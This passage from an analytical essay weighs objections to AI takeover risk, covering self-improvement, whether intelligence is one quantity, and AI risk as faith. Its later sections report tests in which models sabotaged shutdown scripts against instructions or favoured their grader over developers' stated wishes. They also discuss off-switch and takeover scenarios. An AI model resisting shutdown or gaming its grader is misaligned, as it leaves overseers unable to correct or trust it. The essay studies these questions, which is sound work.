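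The same blogger makes the better point that a program can use as much computing power as it gets, whereas a person can't attach a second brain. Chiang had mocked the idea that intelligent systems contain hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how the system works. The blogger replied that computing power is such a knob. The past decade supports this. Developers made their models far more capable by training larger ones on more data, without knowing in any detail how the finished models work. Chiang was therefore wrong to suggest that improving a mind requires understanding it first. But each increase in computing power costs more money than the last.

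Chiang's other main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose you have a compiler that runs slowly and produces slow programs, and you write the code for a better one. You have to translate that code with the old compiler, so the new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow. If you then use the new compiler to translate its own code, you get a compiler that produces fast programs and also runs fast. The program has improved itself, but repeating the step gives you the same program back, so in the model's terms k is zero after the first gain.

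The compiler stops improving because it cannot devise new optimisations, and a person devised the ones it has. It is a good counterexample to the belief that a program need only be applied to itself to keep improving, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can write a better compiler as well as run one. Yudkowsky and one of his readers had argued over the same example long before Chiang's essay. The reader thought that machines could have insight to varying degrees, and that programs were already gradually gaining the ability to modify code, starting with tools that tidy up what people have written.

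Chiang also doubts how far anyone can improve a system in general, as opposed to improving it for a known task. "How much can you optimize for generality?" he asks, in a passage that The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes. He grants that some improvement is possible but says that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit. That is too demanding. The process could have a limit and still be frightening, if the limit is far enough above us. The blogger suggested that it could be a few orders of magnitude above human intelligence, and on this Cegłowski sides with the blogger. In his Idle Words talk he says that the smartest possible mind may be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out. (Both figures assume that intelligence is a single quantity, which other critics deny.)

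### Brain surgery and the opaque network

Cegłowski had already made a cruder version of Chiang's argument about the clever person. He says he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. He suspects that artificial minds will be as well, and says that a sudden takeoff needs some feature of the AI that it can repeatedly optimise to get better at self-improvement.

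Matthew Graves, in MIRI's reply to the talk, wrote that this is one of the obvious ways AIs might differ from people. Someone who invents a better neuron can't install it in their own head. An AI that finds a more efficient way to do the multiplications in a neural network can patch itself, restart and work faster, or it can copy its code and build a "child". This example is weaker than it looks because, as with the compiler, the AI gains nothing by making the same replacement a second time. Graves's other example, a better basic learning algorithm, is more promising, because a system that learns everything faster would also learn faster how to design learning algorithms.

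In his argument from "actual AI," Cegłowski said that real progress in 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data and had little to do with clever self-modifying programs. Once trained, he said, these networks were opaque and could be improved only by retraining them on still more data. Graves barely contested this. He said that it might or might not be true, and that either way people could usefully start on safety before dangerous systems were close.

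Cegłowski described the networks accurately, but retraining is a way around the obstacle he described. A model can write the training code for the next model, prepare the data and run the experiments without adjusting any part of its own network, much as a horse breeder can produce faster horses without being able to read a genome. This also weakens the brain surgery argument, because the model improves the process that makes its successor and doesn't have to operate on itself.

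### How long a round takes

Cegłowski's next argument is about childhood. People are born helpless and need years of contact with the world before they can do much. An AI might develop faster, but it would still have to observe real-world events that take seconds or longer, and at first it would have only humans to talk to. More intelligent animals also tend to have longer childhoods. He concludes that people might have to care for an AI for decades before it was coordinated enough to enslave them.

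Graves replied that nine women can't have one baby in a month, but that machine learning may not work that way. He guessed that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had played about as many games as Lee, although it was about two years old at the time and Lee was 33. In fact AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself, so the example shows that computers can practise very quickly, not that they need as little practice as people. His medical example is better. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000 patients. Britain's National Health Service handles roughly that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of medical experience.

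This is a good answer where the records exist, but a weaker one where the AI needs the result of an experiment that nobody has run. AI research often depends on such experiments, and a large training run can take months, however quickly the AI that proposed it can think. Cegłowski's argument therefore gives some reason to expect each round of self-improvement to take a long time, which would leave people time to notice what was happening. It gives no reason to think that each gain will be smaller than the last.

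### The lone genius and the civilisation

Chiang's most interesting argument is that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole", because scientists build on the work of other scientists. He considers an AI program that is as good as an average programmer and runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do except an assigned programming task, and sees no reason to expect a masterpiece at the end.

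Cegłowski had made the same point with the American sitcom *Gilligan's Island*. The castaways had a brilliant professor who could make a radio out of coconuts, but they never managed to build a boat. He said that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a similar argument from within computer science. His 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" also stressed how much of human intelligence lies outside any one brain. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) followed that December.

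Graves thought Cegłowski had this argument backwards. In Graves's view, the server farm is more like an Einstein on every circuit board than one colossal Einstein, so a single rack could hold several villages of them. A company could add more by copying code, without hiring anyone or running short of talent, and whatever one of them learned could spread to the rest. They would also start with everything humanity has already written down.

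In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021) accepted most of what Chiang said about civilisation but asked why he imagined AI cut off from it. De Vries argued that search engines and neural networks constantly take in what people write and do, and that researchers and AI improve things together, so AI is already part of the process Chiang describes. If civilisation is what improves itself, AI doesn't have to do so alone, though de Vries didn't expect a singularity to result.

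The disagreement is then about numbers. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Google DeepMind's 2026 report "From AGI to ASI" argues that superintelligence could arise even if no single model ever got past human level, as long as computing power kept growing. A thousand copies that multiplied tenfold every year would be a hundred million after five years, and they could think much faster than people and share what they knew. Chiang's locked room would then contain a hundred million people with a library and an internet connection, and it is much harder to argue that they would produce nothing.

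That doesn't refute Chiang's argument. Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, so a hundred million of them are probably much less useful than a hundred million different people. Intel's designers were also helpless on their island because they had no factories, and copying the designers wouldn't have given them any. But Chiang can no longer rely on the principle alone that improvement comes from civilisations. He has to claim that a very large society of AIs would not be a civilisation, or that it would run out of chips and experiments first. The second claim seems too plausible to dismiss.

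### Whether anyone would want it

Ten years before Chiang, Stross had objected to an earlier step in the argument, the creation of a human-level AI. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), a blog post that also covers mind uploading and the simulation hypothesis, he admits he can't prove that such an AI won't rapidly bootstrap itself "to de-facto god-hood". He thinks it unlikely because he doesn't expect anyone to build one. He argues that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped primates survive. People who spend a lot of money on a machine want it to work for them, so they will leave out laziness, emotional instability and motives of its own. Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go or his robot housekeeper to watch television.

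He adds that a conscious AI might have rights. If switching one off could be murder, governments may restrict the research, as they do with human embryos. He also borrows an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, that designers could give an AI a sense of self centred on the person it serves. Such a machine would be very unlikely to make itself smarter. He expects instead increasingly attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

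Robin Hanson, an economist who had just written a post doubting the singularity, called Stross's post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. He argued that most thoughtful believers would agree that designers will leave out human failings, but that this has little bearing on when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, or whether the improvement will happen in one place or across the whole economy. One of Stross's readers similarly complained that he had dealt only with self-improving AI built on a human template. Another said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build it tomorrow regardless of the consequences.

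The readers had the better argument. Stross was right that customers want help rather than company, but he seems not to have considered that AI research is also work and that AI companies would pay a great deal for a machine that did it. An obedient machine can help build smarter machines as well as a wilful one can, since it only has to be told to do so.

### What the labs reported in 2026

By 2026 companies were telling their machines to make themselves smarter. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate, published in September, that its model Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February.

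IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The rating "leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the tasks, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of them.

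A model from the same family did the grading, so the figure calls for caution. More importantly, it measures who does the work, while the dispute is about how fast the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because a share of tasks isn't a share of hours and Claude also helps with the rest. But it fits what Anthropic said in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

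There are signs that Claude is also getting better at the harder parts, such as choosing what to try next, which is close to what Chiang's compiler couldn't do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at a difficult point in a real project. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

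Google DeepMind has given evidence both for and against this objection. In October 2026 the lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment. On November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

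These can both be true, partly because Kavukcuoglu uses the term loosely, to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next AI. According to the same article, about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but quicker coding could well produce more frequent releases without making each model a bigger advance than the last. Chiang could fairly say that this is a civilisation improving its tools, as it always has, but he can no longer say that computers have no part in making computers smarter. Stross's expectation that nobody would want such a machine has held up less well than Chiang's objection.

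A steady rise would suggest that k is exactly 1, with each round adding as much as the last, only if Google had held everything else constant, and it had not. Alphabet, its parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a lab that buys more chips every year can make steady progress even if its AI contributes very little. Each advance may also have been harder to find than the one before, with the AI's help making up the difference. Estimating k would require keeping staff and computing power fixed and measuring, over several generations of models, how much each one speeds up the making of the next. None of the published figures comes from such a test.

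Even a good estimate of k might not hold for long. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go ten times as fast. At 95%, it would go twenty times as fast. Automating the last few human steps therefore speeds up the work far more than automating the first few, so k could stay low for years while people still do part of the research, then rise quickly as AI takes over the rest. Anthropic has outlined such a future, in which, according to The Decoder, only computing power limits the pace. If the supply of chips grows slowly, k could fall again just after people stop doing the research.

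## The objection that intelligence is not one quantity and brings no will to power

The model of self-improvement built on k treats intelligence as a single number that can increase. Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker deny that intelligence is a single number, and Pinker also denies that a highly intelligent machine would want to take over. People often discuss these objections together. For example, the description of the sceptic Michael Shermer's November podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), has consecutive sentences on whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means. But either objection could be right even if the other is wrong. A machine might have no overall level of intelligence and still seize every computer it could reach, or it might be more intelligent than any person and want only to answer questions.

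Pinker made his case in a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The next year, in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*, he complained that a critic had met his arguments with "just appeals to the authority" of people the critic agreed with. Fuller replies came later. Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in June 2022, and Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but restated his position in four arguments. Alexander (2026) answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer essay in November.

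### Smarter at what?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly (2017) complains that technical people, including Bostrom, draw intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". This picture makes it easy to imagine the line extending further. Kelly responds with five "heresies", the most important of which is that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call the squirrel a genius.

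Kelly is right that intelligence doesn't fall on a single line, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that intelligence consists of three abilities, and that a person scores 6, 5 and 4 on them while a machine scores 9, 8 and 7. The machine comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted. If the machine instead scores 9, 8 and 2, which one is smarter depends on the weights, and "smarter" becomes the loose word that Kelly says it is. Today's AI systems look more like the second machine, but the superintelligence argument concerns the first. MIRI's definition requires superiority in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", so it doesn't need a single scale.

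A dangerous machine might not need every ability on the list. It would only have to be better than people at the skills that win conflicts, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers. A squirrel's memory, for example, doesn't help it stop a developer from cutting down its tree. Kelly's point does suggest one kind of safety, since a machine with one serious gap in its abilities might fail at a plan that required all of them.

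CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's essay unconvincing. Two of his other heresies, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite and that intelligence is only one factor in progress, are probably true, but they don't show that the limits are close to the human level. His claim that human minds are not general-purpose, and that AIs won't be either, is a more serious challenge. Matthew Graves, in MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, gives an answer that also applies to Kelly's claim. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, yet evolution can't have given people a separate part of the brain for each, since their ancestors built none of these things. Whatever people have that mice lack must be fairly general, even if it is far from enough to let a mind do anything.

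Pinker's version is more careful than Kelly's. In *Enlightenment Now* he objected to treating intelligence as a miraculous elixir that can solve any problem. In 2022 he told Aaronson that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that he expected "better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence. The first of the four arguments in his September letter likewise describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, the language model that prompted their debate, and his own side by its abilities.

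Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a GPT model will be more intelligent than people. He said his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no good reason to expect this at any particular level, including just below human intelligence. He also reminded Pinker at some length how often he had doubted that the next model would be much better.

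Alexander then argued that intelligence may be closer to a single quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, in primates and, more loosely, in birds. Alexander says it also appears across generations of AIs. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

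The evidence from AI is weaker than it sounds. Successive GPT models differ in computing power, data and training methods, so they could improve at everything together even if translation and forecasting had little in common. Similarly, if you tested a school's pupils on reading, running and long division, the older ones would do better at all three, and a statistician would find a strong common factor, which would be age. But improvement across the board is enough for Alexander's purpose. He wants to know whether the next model will be better at most things, just as a parent can expect a child to read and run better next year without a theory that unites the two.

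The two men may also disagree less than they think. Pinker told Aaronson that he wasn't denying *g*, which he compared to horsepower, a meaningful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison supports Alexander's position at least as much as Pinker's. Buyers can compare two trucks by horsepower, and the stronger one will pull the heavier load whether or not they understand engines.

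A newer form of the objection is more damaging, though mostly to a different part of the case for AI risk. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that a later search for expert definitions found about seventy. Without offering another definition, Brock argues that, whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified treating it as a quantity.

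Geologists have a scale of this kind for hardness. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, so "harder" has a clear meaning, but the numbers on the scale give only the order, and a mineral marked 10 is not necessarily twice as hard as one marked 5. If intelligence is like that, Alexander can still say that one model is smarter than another, but neither he nor anyone else can do arithmetic with intelligence. Cegłowski's figure of sixty thousand times human intelligence would mean nothing, and a k of 0.9 or 1.1 would have to describe something countable instead, such as the speed of research. Brock's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust calculations about an intelligence explosion, but it gives little reason to think that machines can't surpass us.

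### Cats, emus and electricity

Pinker's first argument also holds that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *Enlightenment Now* had already argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. The point is correct, and it rules out the "perfect omniscience" that Pinker attributes to the other side, but a machine doesn't need to be omniscient to be dangerous. Human scientists depend on experiments too, and some learn far more than others from the same result.

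The limit would slow a machine down most in biology or politics, where results come slowly. In software, a machine can test an attack on its own copy of a program as many times as it needs, and in mathematics it may need no experiments at all. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Cegłowski gives funnier reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power. He says that Hawking couldn't have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that Einstein probably could have got it in, but by physical strength. He also cites the Australian army's attempt to massacre emus in the 1930s, when the emus outmanoeuvred the soldiers.

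In MIRI's reply, Graves thinks that Hawking's trouble with the cat is weak evidence about what a machine with an internet connection could do. Such a machine could trade stocks, send email, make phone calls, rent computers, hire staff and copy itself elsewhere. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit to put it there. He adds that people are much easier than cats to influence with words alone, because they act on abstract ideas and can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed. This seems right, and it is a flaw in the joke, since Hawking fails with the cat partly because it can't understand him.

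On the emus, Graves says that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. They have also worked out how to give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit it, until too few females remain to sustain the population. The emus' later history supports him, since a bounty on each bird worked much better than the machine guns had. But rats are still doing well after thousands of years. Graves thinks people could probably kill them all with an engineered disease but hold back for fear of side effects. That is a guess, and it doesn't show how long such a victory would take. The army could try again after losing to the emus, but people might switch off an AI after its first attempt failed.

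The machine would also depend on people for some time. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points in Rand's voice, reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Pinker is right about the present, since a machine that killed the staff of its power stations would soon lose electricity. That protection would end once robots could run the stations, and a machine capable of planning would have a reason to behave well until then.

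### A wish to dominate

Pinker's best-known argument, which he makes in *Enlightenment Now*, is that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with wanting things. He says intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for dominance because natural selection is competitive, and our ancestors did better by dominating their rivals. An engineer need not give a machine that desire. Pinker jokes that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. In 2022 he listed "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination" among his opponents' errors.

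Most of this objection is the orthogonality thesis, though Pinker and Bostrom each emphasise the part that supports their own case. Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want to rule us, and Bostrom that it need not care about us. Both are right, but Pinker leaves out instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine may seek power as a means to other goals. Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* noticed the omission. One, an admirer of Pinker's books, was saddened that he had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with the idea.

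Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason not to let anyone switch it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot expects a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it first disables the switch, and the delay adds a 1% chance of failure, it succeeds 99% of the time. A robot that judges plans only by whether the coffee arrives will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no interest in ruling anyone.

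Power-seeking therefore doesn't require a drive for dominance, so Pinker's argument fails against the people he most wants to answer. It still works against the film version of the risk, in which machines rise up because they resent their masters. Even there, he may be too confident about the machines companies now build. Natural selection didn't shape language models directly, but they learn from text written by people, whom it did shape, and that text is full of ambition and revenge. A model could pick up a habit of dominance by imitating it.

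The coffee example is also narrow. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off only until it hands over the cup, and it has no more reason to conquer the café than Konstantinou's pedestrian had to conquer the city. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has only one goal, and Pinker can fairly ask who would sell such a machine, since customers who want coffee don't want a robot that fights its owner.

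Russell agrees that engineers should build something else, and suggests a robot that is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that the plan will do 10 worth of harm. Going ahead is worth 6 on average. If the robot leaves its off switch working, and the owner knows which case it is, the owner will stop the harmful plan, and the average rises to 8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and weakens if it thinks the owner often makes mistakes. Russell and Pinker both believe that people could design a machine that doesn't resist being switched off, but Russell thinks it will take new research, while Pinker expects it from ordinary good engineering.

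Cegłowski suggests that complex minds have complex motives, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He adds that an advanced AI might be as unambitious as a roommate he once had, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but "lie around and play World of Warcraft between bong rips".

Graves answers in MIRI's reply that a complex understanding of the world can serve a simple goal. A corporation that maximises the present value of its profits needs elaborate plans and departments, but its goal can be stated in one sentence. A machine that ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce will choose building a factory over writing poetry, and an eloquent defence of poetry won't change how many paperclips each plan produces. This shows that clever machines with simple goals are possible, but not that they are likely. Graves also acknowledges that human goals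 seem to change with time and circumstance.

Graves takes the roommate example more seriously. He says people aren't maximisers, so it may be possible to build AIs with limited aims, but someone has to work out how, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Laziness has since turned out to be quite easy to produce by accident, because a trained model can easily stop too early or abandon a task. But his claim was reasonable in 2017, when researchers still tended to imagine writing an AI's goal down as a formula. His argument about money has lasted better. Commercial pressure selects against AIs like the roommate, because no company will pay for a brilliant machine that plays games all day, and companies pay a great deal for one that keeps working on a problem overnight.

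Resisting shutdown is still far from seeking conquest. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea is so vaguely defined that it may never have made a real prediction, and that on the best reading it describes AI behaviour badly. Arepo, who claims no expertise, groups it with sweeping forecasts made before there was any evidence, most of which failed. "Incoherent" is too strong, since it is clear why the coffee robot disables its switch. But the criticism is fair to people who treat the idea as a forecast. The idea identifies a reason that a planner would have, but not how strong the reason is, how consistently the machine plans, or what else the machine cares about.

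### The brilliant machine that misreads its orders

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also mocks the idea that an AI could be clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so stupid that it wrecked the world by misunderstanding a request. He says that choosing actions that satisfy conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and that engineers could hardly forget to install it. He finds it just as odd to suppose that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. In his September letter, Pinker still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material.

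The superintelligence in the paperclip story could know that its makers never wanted a planet of paperclips and make them anyway. Similarly, a tax lawyer usually knows what the legislators intended, and may have found a loophole by studying their intentions. The lawyer still uses the loophole because it helps the client.

Pinker has trouble rejecting this, because it follows from his own argument about motives. If goals come from outside intelligence, understanding what people want can't by itself make a machine want it too. To keep his argument about misreading, he has to define intelligence to include good judgement about goals, and then he can no longer say that being smart is different from wanting something. The other half of the passage, about the engineers, is stronger. They will test their machines, and a product that floods a town to keep a reservoir at the right level won't stay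 on the market long.

Testing helps less if the machine knows it is being tested. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting one ending of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases, covers the prairies in factories and solar panels, and then kills everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". Pinker finds this incredible, and it may well be. But neither of his objections applies to it, because the AI has not misread an order and shows no lust for domination. The scenario requires the AI to have acquired a goal that its makers didn't intend and didn't detect, and whether training can produce such a goal is a question for experiments.

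### What models do in tests

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied a question close to that one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one such run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions more often chose the one the grader favoured.

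This counts against the argument about misreading, because the researchers had told the models what the users or developers wanted, so ignorance can't explain the choice. No one had to build in the tendency to please graders, either, since it developed during training. Pinker contrasts evolution, which produces unwanted motives, with engineering, which produces the ones we choose. That contrast seems too sharp when engineers work by rewarding behaviour and seeing what develops.

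The experiment provides much less evidence about whether intelligence brings a will to power. A model that writes whatever its grader likes is not necessarily seeking power. A far more capable model with the same habit might seek control of the grading as the surest way to a good grade, but the experiment didn't test for that, and it left out the safety training that companies normally use to correct such habits. The experiment also has no bearing on whether intelligence is one quantity. The evidence for that dispute is the record of which abilities rise together from one model to the next.

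Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something nearer to Russell's robot in 2025. It gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were merely confused by conflicting orders. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models they tested complied.

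That result partly supports both sides. The models seem to have resisted shutdown in order to finish their work, as one would expect from Russell's argument, and a better instruction stopped them, as one would expect from Pinker's. In a larger study later that year, however, Palisade found that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when the instructions expressly forbade it. The models were solving simple math problems, and avoiding shutdown would only have let them complete a few more.

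## The objection that belief in the risk is a faith or a sales pitch

Most of the people who test whether AI models resist shutdown were worried about the danger before they ran any tests. Many outside critics think a sceptic should start with that worry and ask why anyone came to believe in dangerous superintelligence. Some answer that the belief is a religion, and others that it is a way to make money. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since a sincere believer isn't running a con, but in the autumn of 2026 several critics combined them by saying that the engineers believe in the danger and the companies profit from that belief.

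### A god that programmers build

The second half of Cegłowski's talk, posted on Idle Words, is about what the belief does to people. Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he says committed atheists have regained the comforts of faith by imagining that they will build God instead of worshipping one who already exists. In the belief he describes, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is benevolent if the programmers were careful and the Devil if they weren't. Believers think the end is near and everyone must act now, and he adds, "And of course, they need money!" He counts four routes to immortality in it. A kind AI could invent medicine that keeps you young, scan your brain, or rebuild you from other people's memories, and if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept a backup.

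Cegłowski also objects to the arithmetic. Bostrom imagined all the joy in one future life as a single teardrop, and calculated that the tears of everyone who might ever live would refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. With numbers like these, a tiny probability can justify almost anything. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 10 million lives on average, which is more than most charities could hope to save. Cegłowski compares this reasoning to communism, which excused everything broken in the present by pointing to future happiness.

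That is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous numbers. It matters less to the current dispute, because many believers now give probabilities that aren't tiny. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today would mean more than 800 million deaths on average, without counting people not yet born. The 10% may be far too high, but that is an objection to the estimate rather than to multiplying it by a large number.

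Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci examined popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found promises almost identical to those of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the present world is corrupt, a new one will replace it, and people will live there in better bodies. "The AI Apocalypse", an essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes the same sequence of upheaval followed by a new Eden. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and found both hope and despair about the same expected event. She has also studied people who write online that an algorithm has "blessed" them, usually because a website has sent them customers or viewers. Religious language about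 AI is evidently common even among people who have no theory of superintelligence.

The resemblance to religion is closest among the optimists. Moravec and Kurzweil expected a paradise. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church of AI. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was restarting it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect everyone to die, including those who foresaw it, which would be an unusual belief for an apocalyptic sect. The two groups overlap, though. Yudkowsky initially wanted to hasten superintelligence, and many people who fear it still hope for something like paradise if it goes well.

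A movement can serve as a religion and also be badly wrong. SSRC's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) quotes Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", as writing in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Opponents of eugenics still had to show that its science was poor and its treatment of people monstrous, because its religious ambitions weren't what made it wrong.

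Becker comes closer to doing this in *More Everything Forever*. He argues that Silicon Valley's visions of the future reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, are profitable, and offer an escape from death and other human limits. Lawfare quotes him calling this ideology "sprawling and ill defined", a mixture of longtermists, rationalists and advocates of the Singularity who argue with one another endlessly. (Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and rationalists belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.) Becker also disputes the visions on their merits, explaining for example why Mars would be a terrible place to live. His case against Mars is convincing, but someone could accept all of it and still fear AI. The same problem affects Cegłowski's claim that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also take on "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs",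 including nanotechnology and the conquest of the galaxy. Matthew Graves, in MIRI's reply to the talk, points out that people can believe in the risk and still think galactic expansion is a waste of effort.

### Looking like a cult

Graves concedes that people have often expected the world to be transformed soon, that nearly all of them were wrong, and that many harmed themselves by acting on the belief. But he doubts that studying human psychology can teach anyone much about machines. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the arguments and results to find out which one can.

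He argues more generally that a useful objection works better against false beliefs than true ones. An insult works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but showing a contradiction works only against the second. Calling a belief a religion is closer to the insult, because it applies about equally well to strange beliefs whether they are true or false. Graves imagines the plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could have said this truthfully, so a listener who judged by past cases would have dismissed him.

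The listener would still have been right to ask for evidence first, since most people who promise to save a billion lives fail to, and Graves would presumably agree. Cegłowski had called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. The comparison was fair in 2016. By 2026 there was more evidence to ask for, because researchers had run shutdown tests on real models and argued over the results, as happens in any ordinary science. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again in June and quoted Cegłowski's line without his qualification about the technology.

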